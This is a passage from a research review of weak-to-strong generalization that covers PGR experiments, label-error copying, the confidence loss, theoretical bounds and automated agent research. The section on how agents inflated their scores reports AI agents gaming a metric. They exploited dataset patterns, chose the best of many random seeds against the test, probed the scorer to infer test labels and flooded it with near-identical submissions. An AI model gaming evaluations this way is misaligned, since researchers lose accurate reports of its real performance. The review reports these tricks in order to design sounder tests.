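In the Qwen3 experiment, the supervisor found the right move in only 6.9% of test puzzles, so presumably more than 90% of the labels it gave the student were wrong. A 14B student trained on those labels still reached 38.1%, compared with 39.9% for the same model trained on correct moves. OpenAI's weakest supervisors, by contrast, had produced a PGR of almost zero. If the Qwen3 supervisor's mistakes were scattered, the student may have averaged them out, but the experiment did not establish this. OLMo2's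 supervisor was far more accurate, at 28.5%, but its students recovered much less of the gap, so the supervisor's accuracy alone is a poor guide to PGR.

This result should not be treated as a refutation of the 2023 trend, for two reasons. First, the largest Qwen3 student had only about 23 times as many parameters as its supervisor, and OpenAI had also found good PGRs across small gaps. Second, the Qwen3 students seem to have learned much of the task during fine-tuning, whereas OpenAI's largest models could already solve many puzzles. In a separate test with the 1.7B and 4B models, both were still below 2% accuracy after training on 1,000 correctly labeled puzzles, and they improved sharply only between 5,000 and 10,000. Elicitation concerns students that already have a skill, and a trend measured on students that are still learning it may not apply to them.

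### Preference data with newer models

*When In-Distribution Gains Fail* is the closest newer counterpart to OpenAI's reward-modeling experiment. It trained reward models on six public datasets of helpful and harmless replies, with Llama 3.2 1B supervising Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 1.7B supervising Qwen3 8B. PGR varies widely between datasets because the supervisor and the ceiling were often only a point or two apart. Averaging the accuracies over all six datasets before calculating PGR gives more stable figures of about 0.84 for Llama and −0.16 for Qwen3. The test sizes imply standard errors of roughly 0.2 and 0.6, respectively, so the Qwen3 figure is too imprecise to support a conclusion, but the Llama figure is well above OpenAI's 0.1.

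One possible reason is that the Llama models were already instruction-tuned, while OpenAI's were base models. A model trained to give the replies people want should recognize such replies more easily. This would fit the idea that base models do not already have a good representation of the task, but the study did not compare tuned students with untuned ones. The Llama student was also only eight times the size of its supervisor.

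*When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) trained students directly on preferences, without a reward model. Models with 125 million or 500 million parameters chose between pairs of replies, and students with 8 to 14 billion parameters learned from those choices. Over nine comparisons, these students averaged 66.0, against 65.0 for students trained on human choices, and they scored higher in five of the nine. The study did not report PGR. Its results suggest that on some public preference data, human labels are hardly better for training than those of a very small model, which would leave little gap for a PGR experiment to measure.

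No newer study appears to have measured how PGR on preference data changes with student size. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* used one student size per model family, so the evidence for the flat trend in reward modeling still comes from OpenAI's private data and its 2023 models.

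## Checking whether the student uses its own knowledge or copies errors

Two students can have the same PGR for different reasons. One may have learned the task well but copied many of its supervisor's mistakes, while the other rejected most of those mistakes but made more of its own. A forecaster needs to know which happened, because a change in student size could affect copied mistakes and new ones differently. Researchers can tell the two cases apart by looking at how the student answers the questions its supervisor got wrong.

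### Agreement with right and wrong answers

Student-supervisor agreement is the share of test questions on which the two models give the same answer. At 100%, the student has the same accuracy as its supervisor and a PGR of 0. Lower rates are hard to interpret because they include both agreement with the supervisor's correct answers, which is desirable, and agreement with its mistakes. Burns and colleagues therefore measured the two separately.

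On yes-or-no questions, the two rates determine the student's accuracy:

student accuracy = w × a + (1 − w) × (1 − b)

Here w is the supervisor's accuracy, a is how often the student agrees with the supervisor on questions the supervisor got right, and b is how often it agrees on questions the supervisor got wrong. The last term is correct because a student that rejects a wrong answer to a yes-or-no question must be right.

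Suppose the supervisor is 70% accurate and the strong ceiling is 90%. A student that copies 97% of the supervisor's correct answers (a) and 63% of its mistakes (b) reaches 79% accuracy, for a PGR of 0.45. A student that copies only 85% of the correct answers but 35% of the mistakes reaches the same accuracy and PGR.

With naive fine-tuning, overall agreement between student and supervisor was high on all three of OpenAI's tasks, and often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy. When agreement exceeds the supervisor's accuracy, the student must have copied some mistakes, because agreement on correct answers alone can't exceed that accuracy.

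Burns and colleagues were surprised to find that larger students copied fewer of the supervisor's mistakes than smaller ones, since larger students have more capacity to learn them. The trend was strongest on the questions the supervisor got wrong, and it did not depend on early stopping. They suggested that pretrained models may have difficulty fitting the errors of smaller pretrained models, at least when fine-tuning data is limited.

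This is good evidence for the hopeful view of weak supervision, but agreement also fell with student size in chess and reward modeling, where PGR did not rise. A chess position has many wrong moves, so a student can replace its supervisor's wrong move with another wrong one. Reward modeling has only two answers, so a student that rejects many more wrong labels but gains little accuracy must also be rejecting more correct ones. Falling agreement is therefore encouraging only if the student's accuracy rises with it.

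### Learning mistakes within one pass

In reward modeling, accuracy rose and then fell within a single pass through the training data when the gap between supervisor and student was wide, but usually rose throughout when the gap was small.

This decline apparently happened because the students learned general patterns in the supervisor's mistakes and applied them to new cases. Ordinary overfitting, in which a model memorizes examples it sees repeatedly, cannot explain the decline, because the students saw each training example only once and were tested on new examples.

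This is compatible with the finding that larger students copy fewer mistakes. A large student may copy more mistakes at the end of training than it did halfway through, but still fewer than a small student. A student with a low PGR at the end of training may therefore have been considerably more accurate earlier.

EleutherAI suggested a statistical interpretation. Weak labels are better evidence for the supervisor's rule than for the correct one, since the supervisor's rule produced them. But pretraining gives the student a strong prior, or initial leaning, toward the correct rule. On this view, the student does well while the prior outweighs the labels, and does worse as evidence for the supervisor's rule builds up.

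### Equally accurate labels with different errors

How much a student copies its supervisor's mistakes depends on whether the mistakes follow a pattern. Suppose a supervisor labels 1,000 yes-or-no questions and gets 300 wrong.

If the 300 errors are random, about 70% of the labels in any group of similar questions will be correct. In a group of 50, the chance that most labels are wrong is well under 1%. A student that learns what most of the labels in each group have in common will learn the correct rule. It can't predict which labels will be wrong, so copying errors won't help it match new labels.

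Now suppose the supervisor gets the 300 longest questions wrong and the other 700 right. The long questions then have no correct labels to offset the wrong ones. A student can match every label by finding the correct answer and reversing it whenever the question is long. It would score 70% on the test, the same as its supervisor, so its PGR would be 0. A student that didn't learn to reverse its answers on long questions would score higher.

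Burns and colleagues ran this kind of comparison on their language tasks. They started with correct labels and flipped just enough of them to match the accuracy of a real weak supervisor, choosing which ones to flip in several ways:

- at random
- on the longest prompts, or on the shortest
- where the strong ceiling model was least confident
- where the strong ceiling model was most confident and correct.

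PGR varied widely even though every set of labels was equally accurate. Students' accuracy often improved throughout training when the errors were random, but often rose and then fell when the errors came from a real weak model. Students learned the mistakes much faster when the errors were on the longest prompts.

A simpler experiment separated the two kinds of error more clearly. The researchers took the internal features that a mid-sized model computed for a set of science questions and trained small linear classifiers on them as supervisor and student. The student used more of the features than the supervisor did, so it could in principle reproduce the supervisor perfectly. It barely improved on the supervisor. When the researchers instead trained the student on equally accurate labels with random errors, it was far more accurate than those labels.

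They then combined the two, adding random errors to the labels of a supervisor that used 300 features. The student reached roughly that supervisor's original accuracy, because it averaged out the random errors but kept the supervisor's own. Making mistakes even easier to copy can remove nearly all the benefit, as it did when the researchers put the supervisor's answer in the prompt.

Supervisor accuracy alone cannot predict PGR. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) gives a mathematical example of two situations in which supervisors have the same average squared error, 5, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. The difference depends only on whether the largest errors fall in a direction the student can represent.

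This also helps explain how the Qwen3 chess students could do so well with mostly wrong labels. Because there are many possible moves, correct labels only need to be more common than any particular wrong move in similar positions. If that is what happened, the result may not carry over to a supervisor that makes the same mistake every time.

Researchers could easily get a high PGR by choosing a supervisor with random errors. Burns and colleagues warned against reading much into such results, because the errors that matter in the end are human ones, which are unlikely to be random.

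### The confidence loss

The confidence loss reduces copying by adding a second term to the standard loss:

loss = (1 − α) × CE(prediction, weak label) + α × CE(prediction, student's own answer)

CE is cross-entropy, the standard loss for classification, which grows as a prediction moves away from its target. The weight α sets how much the student's own answer counts. On the yes-or-no language tasks, training worked as follows:

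1. The student gives each example in a batch of 32 a probability that the proposed answer is correct.
2. The training program sets a threshold so that half the probabilities are above it. It turns those into a firm yes, or 1, and the rest into a firm no, or 0.
3. It mixes each firm answer with the weak label to make a new target, and adjusts the student toward that target.
4. The weight α starts at 0 and rises steadily over the first fifth of training. It reaches 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others.

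Suppose the weak label is 0.3 and the student's prediction is 0.8. Naive fine-tuning would pull the student down toward 0.3, changing its answer from yes to no. With α at 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.3 + 0.75 × 1, or 0.825, so the student becomes slightly more confident in its yes. With α at 0.5, the target is 0.65, so the student becomes less confident but still answers yes.

The weak labels still matter because α starts at 0, so the student learns only from them early in training. This presumably teaches it the task before its own answers start to count. The threshold in the second step keeps the firm answers evenly split, matching the equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers in the data. This balancing made little difference in most cases but helped a lot in a few. The researchers considered it practical only for tasks with few possible answers.

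The confidence loss raised median PGR on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80% for the weakest supervisor and the largest student. On many datasets the student recovered almost the whole gap. Smaller students did slightly worse with the loss than with naive fine-tuning, and the loss did not help on every dataset.

The agreement analysis suggests that the method worked for the intended reason. Students' agreement with their supervisor fell mainly on questions the supervisor got wrong. In a few of the most successful cases, students matched the correct answers more often than they matched their supervisor, even though they had trained only on the supervisor's labels. When the gap between supervisor and student was wide, students also gained less from stopping training at the ideal moment, about 5 percentage points of PGR instead of 15.

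But the confidence loss strengthens whatever answer the student already favors, including a wrong one. The 80% result shows that large models' own answers to these benchmark questions were mostly right. On a task where a model initially favors an answer its supervisors don't want, the same loss could make the model harder to correct.

### Weaker results in small models

EleutherAI's comparison gave much weaker support, because the confidence loss did not beat the standard loss by a statistically significant margin. A test of the average difference gave p = 0.135, and a rank-based test gave p = 0.079.

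This is consistent with OpenAI's result. EleutherAI estimated where its two models would fall on OpenAI's graph and found that the confidence loss had made little difference there either. OpenAI's large gains came from much larger students with much weaker supervisors, which EleutherAI did not test.

EleutherAI also tried using the student's actual probabilities in place of firm answers, and training only on examples where the student was still unsure. Neither was convincingly better than the standard loss. In another experiment, it had a trained student relabel the data and then trained a fresh copy on the new labels, but two rounds of this brought no consistent improvement. EleutherAI warned that many such rounds might lead the student toward whatever rule it most naturally learns, even if that rule is unrelated to the task.

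EleutherAI concluded that ordinary weak-to-strong training may already elicit nearly everything the strong model knows about these tasks. If so, where the ceiling model did better, it probably learned something new from the correct labels. A PGR below 1 would then not always mean that weak supervision had failed to elicit existing knowledge.

### Making knowledge easier to elicit

Generative fine-tuning addresses a different cause of low PGR than the confidence loss, which helps only if the student already tends toward the right answer. In reward modeling, a base model may not do so. Burns and colleagues call a concept salient when the model represents it prominently enough to be elicited with weak labels.

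Before training the student on the weak labels, the OpenAI team gave it extra training on the text of the conversations, which they called generative fine-tuning. Earlier research had found that a language model trained on online reviews learned to represent sentiment without labels marking the reviews as positive or negative. The team hoped that reading many replies would make their quality salient to the model in the same way. Generative fine-tuning raised PGR by 10 to 20 percentage points in the main experiment, and PGR also rose when the supervisors had the extra training.

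The researchers left out the rankings and included even the replies that people had ranked worst. The method can therefore be used without correct labels, although it needs relevant text.

Burns and colleagues also measured salience more directly on a selection of the language tasks. They trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers that use a model's internal activations as input and leave the model unchanged. With correct labels, probes on the base model averaged 72% accuracy and full fine-tuning averaged 82%. They then fine-tuned the model on weak labels and trained a new probe on correct ones. This probe reached 78%, noticeably higher than the accuracy of the weakly trained student's own answers.

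Training on flawed labels therefore made the correct answers easier to find inside the model, even though the student's output still contained copied mistakes. PGR measures only the output, so it can underestimate how much knowledge weak supervision has brought out. However, reading that knowledge with a probe required correct labels.

### When disagreement guarantees improvement

The experiments suggest that a student improves by disagreeing with its supervisor in the right places. Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved a version of this for tasks where models predict a number:

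student error ≤ supervisor error − disagreement

The student's error, the supervisor's error and the disagreement between them are all average squared differences. Each error compares a model's predictions with the correct values, and the disagreement compares the trained student's predictions with the supervisor's. If the supervisor's error is 9 and the disagreement is 4, the student's error is at most 5. A student that matches its supervisor exactly has a disagreement of 0 and does not improve on the supervisor.

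The proof uses geometry, treating each rule the student could learn as a point in a region. The supervisor's rule is a point outside the region, and training moves the student to the nearest point inside it. If the region contains the correct rule and is convex (it has no dents or holes), the lines from the student to the supervisor and to the correct rule meet at a right angle or wider. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared distance from the supervisor to the correct rule is then at least the sum of the other two squared distances. Rearranging this gives the formula.

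The ceiling model makes no errors in this idealized setting, so the example implies a PGR of at least 4/9, or about 0.44, when calculated from squared errors. The guarantee requires the student to fit the weak labels as closely as it can, so it doesn't cover a student that disagrees with them because of poor training.

The region is convex if training adjusts only a model's final layer, but usually not if it changes the whole model. Charikar and colleagues also proved an approximate version for limited data and for students that can only come close to the correct rule. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extended the result to classification. For the non-convex case, Mulgund and Pabbaraju analyzed weighted averages of several strong models. This adds an error term that shrinks as the number of models grows.

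The formula is attractive for oversight because measuring disagreement requires no answer key, but it can estimate a student's improvement on tasks that no one can grade only if the student can represent the correct rule. Li and Cai showed that it can fail otherwise. They described two situations in which the supervisors, the students and all the unlabeled data are identical, and only the unknown correct answers differ. One student's disagreement with its supervisor is 1 in both, but its error is 1 higher than the supervisor's in the first situation and 3 lower in the second. No amount of unlabeled data can distinguish the two situations, so at least some correct labels are necessary.

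### Which mistakes a student keeps

*Representations Shape Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Xue, Li and Mirzasoleiman, 2025) argues that whether a student copies its supervisor's errors depends on both models' internal representations. The student falls short of its ceiling where the task depends on something that it represents well and its supervisor does not. Suppose a supervisor cannot recognize sarcasm and labels sarcastic reviews as positive. A student with a clear representation of sarcasm can learn that sarcastic reviews count as positive. If the errors match nothing prominent in the student's representations, the student may fit every wrong training label and still answer new questions correctly.

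A more capable student may not copy fewer of its supervisor's mistakes. It has more of the knowledge the supervisor lacks, but it may also represent the patterns in those mistakes more clearly.

Dong and colleagues studied a different source of error, the noise that a supervisor picks up from its own limited training data. To show why it helps when the models share few features, they use the example of identifying a car's brand, where one model might rely on the car's design and another on its logo. If the supervisor relies on design and the student on logos, the supervisor's mistakes are effectively random to the student and average out. In the simplest version of their theory, a student with 100 features and 1,000 weak labels keeps only a tenth of the noise from features it does not share with the supervisor.

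More labels help in that case, but in other cases they can erase the student's gain over its supervisor. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) analyzes linear models in which student and supervisor have the same capacity. With fewer labels than adjustable parameters, the student cannot fully reproduce its supervisor. If what it leaves out is mostly noise, it beats its supervisor. The student misses too much of the useful signal when it has too few labels, and it reproduces all of the noise when it has too many.

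They then gave the student more features than its supervisor. Sometimes the limited number of labels still filtered out errors, and adding labels eventually erased the gain. In other cases the limited number of features filtered them out, and adding labels was harmless or helpful. This fits Dong and colleagues' simulations, where more labels generally raised PGR. The student in those simulations had half as many features as its supervisor, so it could not absorb all the supervisor's errors however many labels it received.

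### The role of pretraining

These theories mostly take the student's knowledge as given. *The Mechanism of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Awano and Suzuki, 2026) examined how training brings out that knowledge in a simplified reward model. It assumed that pretraining had narrowed each task to a small set of possible directions in the data without identifying the right one. Awano and Suzuki proved that training on a weak model's outputs can then find the right direction, and that the number of examples needed depends on the size of this set, not the full size of the input. This makes the elicitation argument precise, but it relies on pretraining having already ruled out most directions, and they checked it only on synthetic data.

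Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, analyze a mathematical model in which a student that starts from random parameters learns almost nothing about a hard task, even from correct labels. In this model, pretraining can put the student close enough to the right answer for a weak supervisor's labels to pull it closer, until the supervisor's consistent errors stop further progress.

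### Tests on language models

Yao and colleagues tested how much pretraining matters by using versions of two models saved at different points in pretraining, 154 of Pythia 6.9B and 317 of OLMo 7B. Supervisors with about 1 billion parameters labeled preferences about helpful and harmless replies, and each saved version learned from those labels. The earliest versions, including roughly the first 15 of Pythia, did not beat their supervisor. Later versions improved and then leveled off with some fluctuation.

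The early failures are not surprising, because a model that has barely begun pretraining may be less capable than its smaller supervisor. Student performance closely tracked how accurately a linear probe could identify the relevant concept in the model before fine-tuning. In one comparison, probe accuracy accounted for about 90% of the variation in student performance. It also predicted performance better than pretraining loss did, which suggests that the salience of the particular concept matters more than general progress in pretraining.

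Xue and colleagues tested their theory with 52 language models on five language tasks, and with small models that predict molecular properties. They compared each student's representations with its supervisor's to calculate how much the student could represent that the supervisor could not. This measure correlated strongly with student performance and did not require task labels. It predicts which pairings will do better, but a developer would still need correct answers to know how accurate any one student is.

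The evidence on training with too many weak labels is less direct. Zeinalpour and Najafi tested their theory only on simple models, but they cite a large study of language models by Busbridge and colleagues (2025). In that study, adding more labels from a weaker teacher eventually made the student overfit to that teacher and drove the gain toward zero, even when the student was much more capable. Two PGR scores from different years are therefore hard to compare if one student trained on many more weak labels than the other.

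Goel and colleagues found across 12 pairs of language models and 15 tasks that students gain more from supervisors unlike themselves. Their similarity measure counts only agreement beyond what the two models' accuracies would produce by chance, because two unrelated models that are each 90% accurate will both be right on 81% of questions. It also treats two different wrong answers as a disagreement.

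They also found that the mistakes of leading language models become more alike as the models become more capable. If that continues, experiments that pair newer models could produce smaller gains even when the training method and capability gap stay the same.

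## Comparing training methods and detecting gamed scores

Researchers can raise PGR with the same two models by changing how the student learns from the weak labels. Published scores may rise from year to year because training methods improve, because researchers search longer for a method that suits one test, or because a flaw in the test lets a student score well without learning the task.

### The same method on different tasks

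*Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* compared seven training methods on questions about science, everyday situations and short passages, with Qwen-14B as the student throughout. The paper's own method first trains the student to estimate how likely it is to answer a question correctly. If the estimate is above 80%, the student learns from its own answer. Otherwise, it learns from the weak label, after the method moves that label closer to the labels of similar questions.

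| Supervisor | Method | PGR, science | PGR, passages | PGR, everyday situations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | Naive fine-tuning | 0.46 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| GPT-2 | Confidence loss | 0.61 | −0.11 | 0.27 |
| GPT-2 | Selective method | 0.65 | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Qwen-1.8B | Naive fine-tuning | 0.45 | 0.18 | 0.21 |
| Qwen-1.8B | Confidence loss | 0.59 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Qwen-1.8B | Selective method | 0.71 | 0.41 | 0.45 |

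The selective method beat the other six in every setting, but its PGR ranged from 0.15 to 0.71. On the passages, the confidence loss lowered PGR by 15 percentage points with GPT-2 as the supervisor and raised it by 15 points with Qwen-1.8B. The ranking of the other six methods also depended on the supervisor. On science questions, a loss that adjusts itself during training came last of the seven with GPT-2 and second with Qwen-1.8B. A PGR therefore describes a particular combination of method, dataset and pair of models.

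Whether a student beats its supervisor can also depend on the test dataset. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* proposed ANCHOR, a method that penalizes the student when its internal representations drift from those it learned in pretraining. A Qwen3 student trained this way on one dataset of helpfulness preferences beat its supervisor by 0.33 points on new examples from that dataset and by 4.69 points on a second dataset, but scored 2.61 points below its supervisor on a third.

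### Filtering out unreliable labels

In June 2026 Uzunoğlu and colleagues reported some of the highest scores so far, using small neural networks they call trust functions to estimate whether a weak label is correct. They train a trust function on the supervisor's internal activations as it answers questions with known answers, so that the network learns to tell right answers from wrong ones. They then use it to rate the supervisor's answers to new questions and train the student only on the highest-rated answers.

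On multiple-choice questions, the published accuracies give PGRs of 0.98 to 1.01 for students with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. On chess, PGR was between 0.97 and 1.15 for the Qwen3 students but only about 0.5 for the two larger OLMo2 students. The filter made the biggest difference in a mathematics experiment where Gemma 3 1B supervised Llama 3.1 8B, raising PGR from −0.07 to 0.92.

These scores aren't directly comparable with OpenAI's, because a trust function needs correct labels that a standard experiment doesn't use. For the multiple-choice questions, the researchers trained it on about 100,000 labeled questions in the same format. For chess, they used labeled puzzles from the same collection as the test. A developer could instead train the student directly on these labels, as with the labels that train a supervisor. OLMo2 13B reached 54.5% accuracy when trained on 50,000 correct moves,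 compared with 41.5% when trained on filtered weak labels. The largest Qwen3 student did better with filtered weak labels (44.1%) than with correct moves (39.9%).

The ceiling in these experiments is also fairly low. On the multiple-choice tasks, the researchers gave every student, including the ceiling model, at most 2,000 examples per dataset. They used the answer key to match the exact number to how many questions the supervisor got right. A PGR of 1 therefore means the student did as well as it would have with the same small number of correct labels, which may be far below its best.

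Filtering changes which examples the student sees as well as how accurate their labels are. The Qwen3 supervisor solved few chess puzzles, but about 95% of the moves that passed the filter were correct, and they came from easier puzzles than average. When the researchers replaced the remaining wrong moves with correct ones, the 14B student scored 43.6%, slightly less than with the weak labels. Using the student trained on corrected moves as the ceiling would lower PGR from 1.13 to 1.01. The weakly supervised student apparently passed its original ceiling mainly because it trained on a better selection of puzzles.

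Trust functions also don't carry over to a different kind of task. When Uzunoğlu and colleagues trained the network on one set of multiple-choice questions and used it on others, its ROC AUC was 0.92. When they trained it on chess and used it on multiple-choice questions, its ROC AUC was only 0.56, and guessing scores 0.5. To use the method on work that nobody can check, people would need similar but easier work that they can check.

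### Nine agents and one score

The largest jump in PGR came from an experiment at Anthropic in which a team of AI agents looked for better training methods. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) describes the experiment. The supervisor was Qwen1.5-0.5B-Chat and the student was Qwen3-4B-Base, both small enough to fine-tune in under two hours. The models learned from two preference datasets to choose the better of two chat replies, and the researchers tested them on new examples from those datasets and on two other benchmarks.

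Two of the researchers first spent seven days tuning four existing methods. The first trained the student on all the weak labels, and the second only on those the supervisor was confident about. The third used no labels, and in the fourth the student learned to write critiques to help the supervisor. Their best PGR was 0.23.

Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the problem for five more days. Each agent had its own workspace, access to the researchers' code and a forum for sharing results. The researchers removed the correct labels from the workspaces, but an agent could submit predictions any number of times to a separate program, which returned a PGR each time. The best PGR was 0.97 after a total of 800 agent-hours, which cost about $18,000.

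The researchers gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting point, such as using interpretability tools or reweighting examples. Without these starting points, the agents soon settled on similar ideas and made less progress. They still reached almost three times the human score, according to *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), Anthropic's summary of the study.

The supervisor, student and test stayed the same, so the rise from 0.23 to 0.97 cannot reflect a more capable student or a different capability gap. This one result would have nearly settled a forecasting question about the best published PGR. The comparison with the human researchers is also uneven, because two people working eight hours a day would work about 110 hours in a week, and these two researchers were tuning existing methods while the agents could invent new ones.

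Some of the agents' methods were close to what the researchers had already tried. For example, one of the four human-tuned methods was training on confident labels. One agent method trained the student for two passes on the half of the labels the supervisor was most confident about, then for three passes on all of them at half the learning rate, and it scored 0.68. Either the details of training matter a lot, or the agents benefited from checking their choices against the test so often.

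### How one of the agents' methods works

The EM posterior method, which had a PGR of 0.78, tries to work out which weak labels are wrong. EM stands for expectation-maximization, a standard technique that alternates between estimating unknown values and updating a model based on those estimates. For chat preferences, the method has six steps:

1. The program asks the untrained strong model which of two replies, A or B, is better. It repeats the question with several wordings and with the replies in both orders, and records how strongly the model favors one reply each time.
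2. For each pair of replies, it notes the supervisor's confidence, the strong model's average preference, how much that preference varies, and whether the two models agree.
3. It uses this information to estimate how often the supervisor is wrong on different kinds of example. Since it has no answer key, it looks for the error rates that best explain the weak labels, allowing for either reply to be the better one.
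4. It combines the strong model's preference with the weak label, using Bayes' rule, to get a new probability that A is better.
5. It adjusts these probabilities, making the confident ones sharper and the uncertain ones softer, and trains the student on them.
6. It uses the trained student's predictions to estimate the supervisor's error rates again, and updates the labels. The program goes through this cycle of training and updating twice.

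Suppose the strong model gives A a 70% chance of being better, but the supervisor chooses B. If the supervisor is unreliable on this kind of example, it might choose B 60% of the time when B is better and 40% of the time when A is better. The new probability for A is then

(0.7 × 0.4) / (0.7 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.6) = 0.61

so the method overrules the supervisor. If the supervisor is more reliable and the two rates are 90% and 10%, the probability for A falls to 0.21 and the method accepts the weak label.

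This works only if the strong model's predictions are informative before training. If the model assigned A and B equal probability, the new label would favor B in both cases, because the supervisor is more likely to choose B when B is better. The method would then have no basis for correcting any of the supervisor's mistakes.

### Transfer to other tasks and a larger model

To test whether the agents' ideas worked on other tasks, the researchers applied two methods developed on chat preferences to checking mathematical solutions and computer code. They could adjust the methods' settings but not add or remove components. The method that had scored 0.97 on chat had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, still about twice the human-tuned score. The other method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made results worse on code. Wen and colleagues attributed the worse code results to the method's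 heavy reliance on the student's untrained predictions, which were much weaker on code.

They also tried the EM posterior method on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system and a dataset of helpfulness preferences. The best configuration improved the test score by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. Anthropic describes the method tested here as the agents' most effective, but according to the full report it was the EM method, which scored well below 0.97. The best method from the chat experiment has apparently not been tested on a production model.

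Wen and colleagues explained that the untrained model's preferences between replies were too weak to correct the labels. They suspected they had failed to bring out what the model knew, because they had only asked it for a single letter, A or B. Letting it reason before choosing might have given clearer preferences, but they hadn't tried this. Their explanation fits how the method works, but until someone tests it with a further experiment, the high scores on small models are weak evidence that the method would help at production scale.

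### How the agents inflated their scores

Some agents raised PGR without getting the student to learn the task. On mathematics, one noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it ignored the supervisor and chose that answer. The code task included solutions written by many different models, and an agent grouped them by the model that had probably written them. Some groups contained more correct solutions than others, which helped it guess the labels. Agents also ran the code against tests they had written, so they no longer needed the supervisor's or the student's judgment.

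Other tricks relied on repeated scoring. Training the same model with different random seeds, which control details such as the order of the examples, gives slightly different results. In an extreme case, an agent trained a model with many seeds, kept the version that scored best on the test, and used it to train the next generation of models.

Agents also used the scores to infer test labels. If a test has 1,000 questions and the performance gap is 10 percentage points, one more correct answer raises accuracy by 0.1 percentage points and PGR by 0.01. If an agent changes a single prediction and PGR goes up, the agent has learned the correct answer to that question. The agents did this for the five test examples they were least sure about. On the hypothetical 1,000-question test, that could add at most 0.05 to PGR, but an agent that made enough submissions could recover the whole answer key.

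The researchers had not predicted these tricks, and the agents found new ones after the researchers tried to block them. Anthropic reported that it detected and disqualified such entries. But Wen and colleagues acknowledged that unlimited scoring had in effect turned their test set into a validation set. The 0.97 therefore comes from the same examples that guided the agents' search. The 0.94 on mathematics is better evidence of a real improvement, because the agents had developed that method on a different task.

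Arcadia Impact, a research organization, described similar behavior in *automated alignment runs are hard to study*, which covers several of its own automated research runs. In one, an agent decided that its hidden test was "noise-dominated" and made more than ten nearly identical submissions in a row so that one might score well by chance. The researcher in charge initially thought the run had gone well. The team discovered the problem only when it questioned copies of the agents about what they were doing.

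### Testing on untouched data

A test can share the training data's flaws even if it contains none of the same examples. Wen and colleagues tested generalization on harder mathematics and coding problems, but methods that exploited patterns in the data did well on those too. A hidden test should therefore come from an entirely different dataset, and researchers should not use it to choose between methods.

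In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, a Qwen3 student trained on preference data with the confidence loss had a PGR of 15.4 on new examples from its training dataset, an implausibly high score that suggests the performance gap was very small. On another dataset about harmlessness, the study's measure of transfer for the same student was slightly negative, at −0.39 points.

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reports an experiment with stricter testing. Agents looked for ways to reduce ten unwanted behaviors, such as deception and flattery, and had to improve on several benchmarks at once. For all ten behaviors, the leading method beat the untrained model on a further benchmark that the agents did not know existed. When agents optimized for only one benchmark, their gains did not generalize. The study measured how much of the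 distance to a perfect score each method closed, so its scores are not PGRs, but it does show that automated search can find improvements that hold up on new tests.

### Limiting and reporting repeated scoring

Even when no method games the score, picking the highest of many scores overstates performance because it favors lucky results. Suppose 150 methods all have a true PGR of 0.5, and their measured scores have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.05. The highest measured score would be about 0.63 on average. An effect of this size would not explain a rise from 0.23 to 0.97, but it could easily explain a small improvement over an earlier record.

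Chen and colleagues acknowledged this bias in their results, where the best score for each behavior was the highest of about 150 methods. They also reviewed all 1,601 methods for cheating and flagged 39. Most of these involved running the same model repeatedly to get a higher score, and one of the 39 reached the top three on its leaderboard.

Wen and colleagues found that limiting submissions suppressed the tricks only when the limit was around ten over hundreds of hours of work. With a looser limit, the agents used their submissions more carefully and the same tricks reappeared. It is more practical to let agents use a development test as often as they need, then score the final method once on data not used in the search. Researchers should report how many methods they scored during development, and retrain the selected method with several new seeds before the final test.

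The form of the submission also affects how easily agents can game the score. Chen and colleagues had agents submit a trained model, which a separate program then tested, so the agents could not change individual answers to see how the score changed. A second AI model checked the training code for forbidden data before the program would score the submission.

### Trying several pairs of models

A method that depends on what the student already knows may work for one student and fail for another. The failed Sonnet 4 test is one example. Another is the difference between Qwen3 and OLMo2 on chess, where the trust function matched or nearly matched the ceiling in one family and recovered only half the gap in the other.

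Model size also affects which ideas look promising. Wen and colleagues found that approaches using reinforcement learning or examples in the prompt mostly failed with their small models, but thought they might work with more capable ones. A search limited to small models could therefore discard the methods that would matter most later. A credible score should come from at least two model families and several student sizes, with the method fixed before researchers try it on the new pairs of models. In a similar test, Chen and colleagues repeated their best methods on models up to 4.7 times as large, and the gains held.

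### Checking that the weak labels were needed

A high PGR is evidence about weak supervision only if the supervisor contributed to it. Wen and colleagues deliberately allowed methods that bring out the student's knowledge in other ways, and one of these had a PGR of 0.93. Without using labels, it searches the student's internal activations for a direction that separates better replies from worse ones. The weak labels then determine which end of that direction means "better" and help select examples for a first round of training. The last stage uses no labels and rewards the student for being confident and for giving the same answer when the replies swap places. Much of the score may therefore come from the student's own knowledge.

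A simple control is to repeat the training with the weak labels shuffled, so that they no longer match their questions. If PGR barely falls, the student could have done nearly as well without the supervisor. Researchers can also compare the result with the student's score before training and with the best method that uses no labels.

These controls are especially important for Qwen models trained with reinforcement learning, because their mathematics scores can rise even when the rewards have little to do with correct answers. Uzunoğlu and colleagues ran their experiment with Gemma and Llama partly because Llama is less prone to this problem. Llama solved 45.8% of the problems before training, 43.0% after training on unfiltered weak answers and 51.1% after training on filtered ones, so training alone was not enough to improve it. But the filter selected problems as well as answers, so a run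 with the same problems and shuffled answers would still be needed to show how much the weak labels contributed.

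## Judging the trend as the capability gap widens

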